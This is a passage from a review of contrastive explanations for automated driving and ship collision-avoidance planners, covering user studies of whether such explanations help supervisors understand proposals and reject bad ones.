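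Participants then answered 30 multiple-choice questions about scenes shown without explanations. Ten were about who had or hadn't broken a rule, ten about what the car would do next, and ten about which statement best fitted the scene. Participants also rated the explanations they had read.

| Explanation | Participants | Average correct answers out of 30 | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
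| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The "why not" group scored significantly higher overall than the "what if" and "what" groups, but not the "why" group. It scored higher than all three on the questions about who had broken a rule and what the car would do next. However, the "why" group gave its explanations higher ratings than the "why not" group did, so a study that relied on ratings would have favored "why" explanations over "why not" ones.

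Omeiza wrote the captions by hand from a template, so the experiment tested the wording of explanations, not the program that would generate them. The template also makes the effect of contrast harder to isolate, because it adds an emphatic statement of the road rule to "why not" explanations of near misses and collisions. Readers of those captions had an obvious advantage when asked who had broken the rule.

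For emergency vehicles, however, the "why" and "why not" templates both consist of a circumstance and a justification. The "why not" group still did significantly better, which is the study's best evidence that contrast itself helps. The templates are just as similar for ordinary driving, but there the kind of explanation made no significant difference.

None of the explanations raised trust. Most trust ratings fell after participants saw the scenarios, and fewer people wanted to travel in automated cars. Some had just seen the car follow the rules and still crash, and one participant said it should have avoided more of the collisions. The lower ratings may be a sensible response to what they saw.

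The thesis also includes a driving-simulator study with 39 people. The study varied how specific the explanations were and how accurately the car perceived its surroundings, and measured how safe passengers felt.

### Explanations from labeled recordings

Omeiza trained tree-based models on driving data to generate explanations automatically. One set predicted collision risk, and another predicted the car's action from labeled recordings. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) describes how the requirements for the explanations came from commentary driving, in which drivers say aloud what they notice and do.

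To build a factual explanation, the program takes the tests along the decision tree's path to its prediction and merges any that overlap. If one test requires a value below 50 and a later one requires it to be below 10, the explanation gives only the second. To build a counterfactual explanation, the program finds the nearest endpoint with a different prediction, goes back to where the two paths split, and reverses the test there.

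A simple decision tree might first test whether the vehicle ahead is slower than the car, then whether the left lane is free. It predicts a lane change if both are true and braking if only the first is true. The answer to "Why not brake?" would be that the left lane is free, and that the car would have braked if the lane had been occupied.

This answer explains the tree's prediction, but the car's planner may have selected the action on a different basis. The model in the thesis predicted the right action in 75 percent of test cases. Even a correct prediction doesn't show that the planner used the same information.

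### Simulating what else could have happened

*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) presents XAVI, a system that explains the decisions of a research planner called IGP2. XAVI takes its explanations from IGP2's own simulations, so it doesn't need a substitute model. IGP2 first estimates where each nearby vehicle is heading. In each simulation, it picks a likely path for every other vehicle and tries a sequence of actions for its own car, such as continuing or changing lane.

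IGP2 gives each simulated drive a reward, which is a weighted sum of parts such as the time to reach the goal, how abruptly the car accelerates, how sharply it turns, and a penalty for a collision. XAVI stores the results in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each event depends on others. The network contains the average and spread of each part of the reward for each sequence of actions, so XAVI can estimate what would probably have happened if the car had done something else.

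In the main example, a car heading straight on changes to the left lane, and a passenger asks why it didn't drive straight. XAVI's explanation is that going straight would probably have taken longer, because the vehicle in front is likely to move right and turn off.

This is close to subtracting one trajectory's costs from another's, but with two complications. If a simulation ends in a collision, IGP2 records only the collision penalty, so there is no travel time to compare. IGP2 also simulates promising actions more often than poor ones, so XAVI may have only a few simulations of the foil to average.

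The later system, CEMA, doesn't need a Bayesian network. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how it explains an action:

1. It returns the traffic to a moment before the action.
2. It simulates 100 ways in which events could have continued from there.
3. It separates the simulations in which the car takes the action from those in which it doesn't.
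4. It compares the average rewards of the two groups to find what the action achieves.
5. It fits a statistical model that predicts from the vehicles' behavior whether the car takes the action. The behavior with the most weight in this model ranks highest as a cause.

For each part *c* of the reward *r*, the fourth step calculates

$$\Delta_c=\mathbb{E}[r_c\mid\text{action}]-\mathbb{E}[r_c\mid\text{no action}]$$

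and ranks the parts by the size of this difference, ignoring its sign. The top-ranked part can therefore be a disadvantage of the action. The ship display's selection rule avoids this by considering only the objectives on which the proposal does better.

In the lane-change example, CEMA first explains that changing lanes will shorten the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why, it explains that the other vehicle is slower. If the passenger asks further, it adds that this vehicle will brake and turn right. CEMA can also explain that the car would have gone straight if the other vehicle hadn't moved in front of it.

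"The other vehicle is slower than us" is a weaker reason for a lane change than "the other vehicle is braking", because it also depends on the automated car's own speed. If the automated car speeds up after changing lanes, the difference in speed is partly a result of the lane change.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated scenarios, and the causes it identified agreed with explanations from the planner's designers. In the lane-change scenario, it still identified the main causes when they increased the number of vehicles to 20, which gave it 180 features to rank.

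In a survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best ones written by other participants. CEMA's explanations scored at least as well. People who had seen explanations trusted automated cars slightly more, though their trust remained low. The survey included no faulty decisions, so it can't show whether the explanations would help a passenger recognize one.

### One lane change, several answers

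An example with invented numbers shows how CEMA's averages can give a different reason than a direct comparison of costs would. A car is behind a vehicle that is braking to turn right, and the planner proposes moving to the left lane. The table gives the average costs over 100 simulations.

| Car's action | Simulations | Travel time | Comfort | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane | 60 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 27 |
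| Brake and stay behind | 30 | 28 | 3 | 1 | 32 |
| Keep lane and speed | 10 | 20 | 4 | 61 | 85 |

Changing lane has a travel time penalty 8 lower than braking, but its penalties for comfort and collision risk are 1 and 2 higher, respectively. Travel time is therefore the decisive objective under all three definitions.

CEMA's formula compares the lane change with the average of the 40 other simulations, which has a penalty of 26 for travel time and 16 for collision risk. The lane change's penalties are 6 lower for time and 13 lower for risk, so the explanation would put collision risk first, although the lane change is riskier than braking. If the car had kept its lane and speed in only one of the 40 simulations and braked in the other 39, travel time would come first. Which reason comes first therefore depends on how often the simulator tries each alternative.

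An explanation of why the car changed lanes instead of braking should compare the lane change only with the simulations in which the car brakes. Gyevnar and colleagues describe contrastive questions this way, but their published algorithm uses all the other simulations for the comparison.

Here is the answer each method might produce to "Why change lane rather than brake?", assuming that a travel-time cost of 1 represents one second.

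| Method | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Omeiza's template | "We aren't braking because the road markings allow a lane change when the left lane is free." |
| Decision tree trained on recordings | "The left lane is free. If it had been occupied, the car would have braked." |
| XAVI | "If we had braked, we would have reached the goal later, because the vehicle ahead is probably turning right." |
| CEMA, comparing only with braking | "Braking would increase the time to the goal." If asked why: "The vehicle ahead is slowing down." |
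| Direct comparison of costs | "Changing lane saves 8 seconds." |

The first two answers explain why the car was able to change lanes, but not what it gained by doing so. The direct comparison states the gain but omits the other vehicle's behavior that makes it possible. XAVI and CEMA include both, which is useful to a passenger who can see that the vehicle ahead is not turning.

None of these answers mentions that the lane change is slightly riskier than braking. A passenger may want to know this most, since several participants in the CEMA survey said they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously.

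XAVI comes closest to identifying the decisive objective from a planner's cost function, because it uses the simulations of the planner IGP2, whose reward has separate parts. But IGP2 is a research planner, and XAVI was tested only in simulation.

### When the driver is a neural network

Omeiza distinguishes modular cars, which have separate programs for perception, planning and control, from end-to-end cars, in which a single model turns sensor data into a path and speed. An end-to-end model usually has no list of costs to compare. Reward decomposition helps only if developers train the model with separate rewards, and a model that learned by copying human drivers may have had no rewards.

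Researchers can still measure what an action achieves, for example by simulating both options and finding that changing lane saves 8 seconds. That doesn't show that the model changed lane to save time, because the drivers it learned from may have changed lane for another reason, such as to keep away from a truck. In that case, citing the 8 seconds as the explanation would present a benefit of the maneuver as its cause.

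CEMA could still rank the behavior of other vehicles, since this step needs only a model that can simulate the traffic and the car's responses. Gyevnar and colleagues expect CEMA to work with trained policies but tested it only on IGP2. To rank objectives as well, someone would have to choose which ones to measure, and the policy may not have pursued any of them.

Other methods train a language model on explanations that people wrote for driving recordings. As Omeiza points out, those people had no part in the driving, so the language model's explanation may be convincing but have little to do with how the driving model reached its decision. Heat maps show which parts of a camera image influenced the driving model, but they are hard for passengers to interpret and don't compare the action with an alternative.

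*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* uses a more reliable approach, changing the suspected cause to see whether the plan changes. Learned planners that rank several trajectories, such as FlowR2A, at least provide foils. But a ranking doesn't explain the choice unless the planner also scores each objective separately.

### Penalties for breaking a rule

Traffic rules can also be part of the planner's objectives. Merhout and Inclezan work with policy-aware agents, programs that receive a penalty for each rule they break and look for the plan with the lowest total penalty. Their sample rules for a self-driving car include stopping at an intersection when pedestrians are crossing. As in SB-MPC, breaking a rule raises a plan's penalty but doesn't exclude it.

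To answer a contrastive question, the program adds the foil as a constraint, solves the problem again and lists the rules that the new plan breaks. For example, if a passenger asked why the car didn't drive on, the explanation could be that driving on would have broken the rule about pedestrians. Each penalty belongs to one rule, so the reason comes directly from the penalties that the planner minimizes.

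Merhout and Inclezan demonstrated the explanations on nurse schedules instead of driving. In one example, a nurse has a Saturday off because the schedule would otherwise break the rule about her preferred day. Of 12 people surveyed, 9 said this explanation made sense on first reading.

In their second example, the program stopped searching at a time limit and used the latest schedule it had found, which broke a rule. According to the explanation, every possible schedule would break some rule, though others might break different ones. But because the search was incomplete, a schedule that broke no rules could also have existed.

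Penalties for breaking rules also explain only some maneuvers. If changing lanes and braking are both legal, neither incurs a penalty, so the program cannot explain choosing one over the other. It would need objectives such as travel time and comfort too, with weights to compare them against the rules.

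## Do contrastive explanations help a navigator judge a proposed maneuver?

Four experienced ship's officers thought contrastive explanations help a navigator judge a proposed maneuver, but no experiment has yet shown that they lead navigators to better decisions. Larger experiments, on ships and elsewhere, suggest that giving reasons helps people understand an automated system and accept its good advice. There is much less evidence that reasons help people reject bad advice.

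### Four officers, four encounters

Jose and colleagues tested their display with four mariners who held, or had held, certificates for senior deck officer positions such as master or chief mate. In sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, the mariners heard what contrastive explanations are and saw a picture of the display. They then imagined supervising a collision avoidance system on a ferry route in calm conditions. The simulated vessel was an 8-meter boat that turns quickly and can reach 34 knots.

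Each officer watched videos of four encounters. The videos started some time before the planner's maneuver. The officers could pause and rewind, although the researchers reminded them that the situation was time-critical. The officers then wrote down whether they accepted or declined the proposed maneuver.

The display included a map with the proposed path in white, the alternative in orange and the original route in faint red. Dots along the proposed and alternative paths were farther apart where the ship would move faster. A table beside the map gave the course and speed for each path, with the explanations in tinted boxes underneath. Another table listed the other vessels and what the system had inferred about them.

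The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals.

| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1: one other vessel | 4 | 0 |
| 2: one other vessel | 4 | 0 |
| 3: two vessels, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| 4: two crossing vessels, one of which the ship must give way to | 3 | 1 |

The three officers who declined the third proposal wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a maneuver that breaks a COLREGs rule. The display had shown all four officers such a maneuver as the alternative. The fourth officer said that having this alternative to compare made it easier to accept the proposal.

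### When was the explanation worth reading?

After the last encounter, the officers answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant neutral or uncertain.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How useful are the explanations for supervising the system? | Generally positive |
| How useful are they for understanding its reasoning? | Positive |
| How useful is an alternative in addition to the original route? | Positive |
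| Was the information sufficient for the decision? | Uncertain |
| How do the explanations affect the ability to react quickly? | A sign of more workload, according to Jose and colleagues |
| What is your overall preference regarding the explanations? | Generally positive |

The conclusion about workload is weaker than the others because the question was about reacting quickly and the study had no separate measure of workload. Jose and colleagues also conclude that explanations can add to the workload in simple encounters but are highly valuable in complex ones. This conclusion depends on the officers' comments, because they gave only one set of ratings for all four encounters. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the trajectory was clear enough without them. Another thought that explanations could be useful with several ships and could shorten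 reaction times.

The officers' uncertainty about whether they had enough information may have had little to do with the explanations, because the display lacked the electronic chart functions, radar plotting and camera view that a navigator would normally have. Jose and colleagues also suggest that a supervisor might want to ask the system about other maneuvers in conversation.

The officers wanted alternatives that differed in passing distance and time until the closest approach. One saw no need for alternatives that reduce speed, since ships rarely slow down to avoid another vessel unless they have to. A program that picks the foil by cost alone may therefore choose one that an officer sees no use for. In the invented cost example, slowing down is the planner's closest alternative to the starboard turn, but this officer might have dismissed it.

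One of the officers who wanted to choose the alternative themselves suggested that the system offer one first and let the supervisor replace it. Another comment was that comparisons would be more useful on a large ship, where a poor choice is harder to correct because the ship responds slowly. The boat in the study was small and responded quickly.

### What four officers can't settle

Every officer saw explanations in every encounter, so the study can't show how many of the 12 proposals they would have accepted without explanations. It also can't show whether the officers were right to accept proposals, because Jose and colleagues did not set out to measure performance and did not classify the proposals as good or bad. The researchers also asked whether explanations make supervisors better at deciding what to accept, but the only evidence on this is the officers' own uncertain rating of the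 information.

The simulations were also simpler than real traffic. Sensing was perfect. The other vessels moved in straight lines and never tried to avoid the ship, so the officers never had to respond to an unexpected turn.

The ratings may also be too favorable. The researchers acknowledge that people often like something because it is new, and they had introduced the officers to contrastive explanations just before asking how useful the explanations were. The sample also included only four officers. Even if all four had liked the explanations, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of similar officers who would like them would extend down to about 40 percent.

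Jose and colleagues call the study exploratory and recommend comparing contrastive explanations with other kinds in realistic simulators or remote operation centers. Such a test should include some bad proposals, as Sukkerd and colleagues' robot experiment did, and a group of navigators who see the same trajectories without explanations.

### Do reasons help supervisors understand the system?

Larger experiments with navigators have tested transparency more broadly, but not explanations of why the system chose one maneuver rather than another. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much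 they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

With more transparency, the navigators had better situational awareness and no higher mental workload. Complex traffic made the task harder at every level of transparency. But transparency canceled out the effect of complexity on how well the navigators understood what was going on, which is one part of situational awareness. This fits the officer's comment that explanations are most useful when several ships are involved.

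The drawback was that the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution when time is short.

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, describes the long design process behind the information in these displays. It involved observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five. Jose and colleagues modeled their own display partly on those displays, so the 34-navigator experiment is good evidence for the information surrounding their explanations, but it did not test the comparison with a foil.

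Other studies disagree about how transparency affects workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review from the same thesis, includes one experiment in which workload rose with transparency, mainly in ratings of physical workload. The researchers suspected that participants were counting the effort of reading more text. Other experiments found that workload fell or did not change. If reading is the main burden, a one-sentence contrastive explanation should add little workload.

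Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested labels, diagrams and simulations that show what a ship's system is doing. The nautical students and licensed navigators who used them in a simulator preferred information that helped them anticipate what would happen next. But the additions did not improve every level of situational awareness, and Madsen and colleagues noticed a tendency toward passive decision-making. A display that makes a system easier to follow may not make supervisors more likely to question it, which is a concern because their job is to step in when a proposal is wrong.

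### Understanding the planner and judging its priorities

A supervisor has to understand what the planner is optimizing and judge whether it is optimizing the right thing. An explanation taken from the cost function mainly helps with understanding. If it reads "Turns to starboard to follow the head-on rule," the supervisor knows which objective favored the turn, but not whether following the rule is the best choice in this encounter.

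The third encounter in the officers' study illustrates the difference. The three officers who declined the proposal may have fully understood it. They wanted to coordinate with the other vessels, and none of the planner's seven costs represents an agreement made by radio. They could not have learned from a better explanation of those costs whether the other vessels would agree.

This also means that an officer can disagree with a proposal for a good reason and still rate the explanation highly, so high ratings for understanding don't show that supervisors can recognize a bad maneuver. Explanations did help people notice mismatched priorities in Sukkerd and colleagues' robot experiment, but those people had exact prices to go by, which a navigator doesn't have.

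An explanation can still help indirectly by showing which information the planner used. For example, if the supervisor knows that the planner does not use radio calls, a call from another vessel is a reason to look at the proposal again.

### Do reasons help people reject bad advice?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect output from an AI system or inappropriately leaving a decision to it. On a ship, over-reliance would mean approving a bad maneuver because the system proposed it. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which advice is wrong.

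Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, did this in a simplified ship collision avoidance game that psychology students played online. In each encounter, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. In the first experiment, students then had eight seconds to pause the game and choose a maneuver. They could turn by 15 or 30 degrees but not change speed.

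Caskade works like a much smaller version of SB-MPC. It gives each turn three penalties from 0 to 1, for passing too close, leaving the original course and going against the traffic rules, then recommends the direction with the lower total. The researchers told students what the three factors were, but not how Caskade combined them. They also deliberately made some of its recommendations wrong.

An earlier version of Caskade ignored the traffic rules. Students often rejected its advice to turn left, even when it was correct, because they had learned that ships should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship. Once Caskade included the rules and students knew this, they followed correct advice to turn left 61 percent of the time, up from 48 percent. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68 percent of the time, down from 85 percent.

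These results are encouraging, but they come from comparing two separate studies. Both the instructions and Caskade's method changed between them, so knowing the factors may not explain the difference. The table shows how often students followed recommendations to turn in the two new experiments.

| Experiment | Students | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students know the three factors | 72 | 72% | 68% |
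| 2: students know the three factors | 56 in both groups together | 74.5% | 51.3% |
| 2: students also see Caskade's confidence | | 76.2% | 60.6% |

In the first experiment, students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. In the second, they were better at telling the two apart, but seeing Caskade's confidence made no significant difference. The confidence ratings may not have been informative enough, since they ranged only from 65 to 80 percent, while the share of wrong recommendations ranged from none in easy encounters to 41 percent in difficult ones.

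Students' trust in Caskade also poorly predicted whether they followed its advice. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.45, so trust accounted for about 20 percent of the variation. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace a count of the bad proposals that people accept.

Pharmer and colleagues gave students general information about the aid, not reasons for each recommendation. The researchers could adapt the game to test contrastive explanations by adding a sentence such as "Turning left passes the other ship at a greater distance but goes against the traffic rules."

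Outside shipping, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied how people responded to advice from an AI system that uses several kinds of data, with and without a plain-language explanation. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time, up from 69.9 percent. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, which was not a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

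Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the advice is right and how much harm a mistake does. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are right, and let accepting a bad proposal be *k* times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Using the percentages from the experiment, the average benefit of an explanation is

$$0.047\,p-0.023\,k\,(1-p)$$

If both mistakes are equally harmful, explanations help whenever more than about a third of the proposals are right. But on a ship, rejecting a good maneuver usually means some extra work for the supervisor, while accepting a bad one could lead to a collision. If 95 percent of proposals are right, the explanations would do more harm than good once *k* exceeds about 39. This calculation is not a prediction, because the 2.3-point drop in overriding wrong advice may be due to chance, but it shows that a small effect on rare bad proposals can matter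 more than a larger effect on the many good ones.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly changed how well people matched their reliance to the quality of the advice. Showing the AI's confidence did improve that match, unlike in the ship game. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that written explanations supporting an AI's answer cause over-reliance, because people believe plausible text without checking it closely.

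None of these three studies focused on explanations that compare the advice with a foil. Buçinca and colleagues tested such explanations in their exercise experiment, and adding a foil made little difference to over-reliance.

People who had seen contrastive explanations later made better choices on their own. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of accountants whose skills had declined over years of using an automated system, which became apparent once the system was withdrawn. A navigator who mostly approves proposals could lose practice in the same way. Contrastive explanations might therefore be useful in simulator training, even if they do little to prevent mistakes during an encounter.

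### Is a contrastive explanation just persuasion?

Miller calls contrastive explanation persuasive because it is one-sided. He compares an imaginary friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why, with another called Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described them during a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

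Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor has to choose among seven possible diagnoses for a patient's skin lesion. The system narrows the list to three without recommending one. If the doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color).

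A similar display for the invented cost example might look like this.

| Maneuver | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard | Low collision risk; follows the traffic rules | Takes the ship farthest off its course |
| Slow down | Stays on course | Somewhat more collision risk; follows the rules less well; loses speed |
| Turn to port | Same collision risk as turning to starboard | Goes most against the traffic rules; leaves the course |
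| Keep course | No change of course or speed | By far the highest collision risk |

A supervisor can see from this table that slowing down is a serious option.

A contrastive explanation can partly answer Miller's objection by including the proposal's drawbacks, so that the supervisor has evidence both for and against it. For example, it might read, "If the ship turns, it will pass farther from the other vessel than if it slows down, but it will go 30 degrees off its course. The planner rates the two options almost equally."

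Other parts of the objection remain. The supervisor still starts from the machine's choice, and Miller believes that recommendations make people fixate on one option. The explanation also compares other maneuvers only with the proposed one. A supervisor who has ruled out the proposed starboard turn, perhaps because of a fishing boat, needs to compare slowing down with turning to port. Miller's approach lets the supervisor compare any two options.

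But removing the recommendation might not be necessary. Miller describes Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anesthesiologists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that a proposal can be a reasonable starting point if the display also gives the evidence against it. However, the trainees were testing their own ideas, and people may be less critical of an idea from a machine.

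Another option is to ask the supervisor for a maneuver before showing the planner's proposal. Miller reports that such methods, known as cognitive forcing, slightly reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments but did not significantly improve overall performance. Participants also liked them least. On a ship, the supervisor's answer would at least give the program a foil that the supervisor had considered.

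There is some evidence on displays that list all the options. *Enhancing Transparency in Human-autonomy Teaming via the Option-centric Rationale Display* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2019) proposes a display for an assistant that recommends where a person should go next. The display lists every possible action and explains why one is the most appropriate. In an experiment with 28 participants, the display increased trust, trust became better calibrated over time, and people accepted more of the assistant's recommendations.

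Higher acceptance is an improvement only if the additional recommendations people accepted were good. The display is also still persuasive by Miller's standard, because its reasons support the recommended action. The experiment shows that people can use a list of options, but it does not show that the list helps them find the assistant's mistakes.

Evidence for and against every option also takes longer to read. A full comparison of the four maneuvers on five objectives has 20 entries, while the display by Jose and colleagues gives two reasons, one for each foil. Miller doubts that evaluative AI would reduce mental effort, and he acknowledges that people might ignore the evidence as they often ignore explanations. But he also cites research in which people who explored their options visually decided faster and more accurately. When a ship is a few minutes from a close encounter, its supervisor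 can probably use at most a two-sided comparison with one serious alternative.

### Should the supervisor have to ask?

The four officers disagreed about when the display should show explanations. Jose and colleagues suggest providing them on request, so that a supervisor who finds the trajectory clear enough doesn't have to read them. This would suit the officer who ignored the explanations in the first encounter.

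The weakness of this approach is that it relies on people asking questions, which they do when something surprises them. A supervisor used to approving proposals may not be surprised by a bad one. The passive tendency that Madsen and colleagues observed would then also reduce the number of questions.

A system could instead choose when to explain. *Adjust for Trust* tests giving people supporting explanations only when their trust is low. The idea is that they will then reconsider good advice they might otherwise reject, and will read the explanation more critically. More reasons in favor of the proposal are unlikely to help a supervisor who trusts the system too much.

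Zhang and colleagues propose that a ship's system choose what to explain, and when, based on an estimate of the operator's current state. The 100 studies they reviewed include ways to measure workload and attention from behavior and brain activity. They found that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in emergencies and when control passes between the system and a person. Operators have the least time to read in these situations, so any explanation would have to come earlier or be very short.

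A simpler system could use the planner's costs to decide when to offer an explanation. The display could always show the trajectories and add an explanation automatically when a serious alternative has nearly the same cost as the chosen maneuver. In the invented example, it would point out the near tie with slowing down, but compare the maneuver with keeping course only if the supervisor asked. The costs don't account for vessels the planner hasn't detected, so the list of detected vessels would have to stay on the screen even when the planner's choice looks clear.
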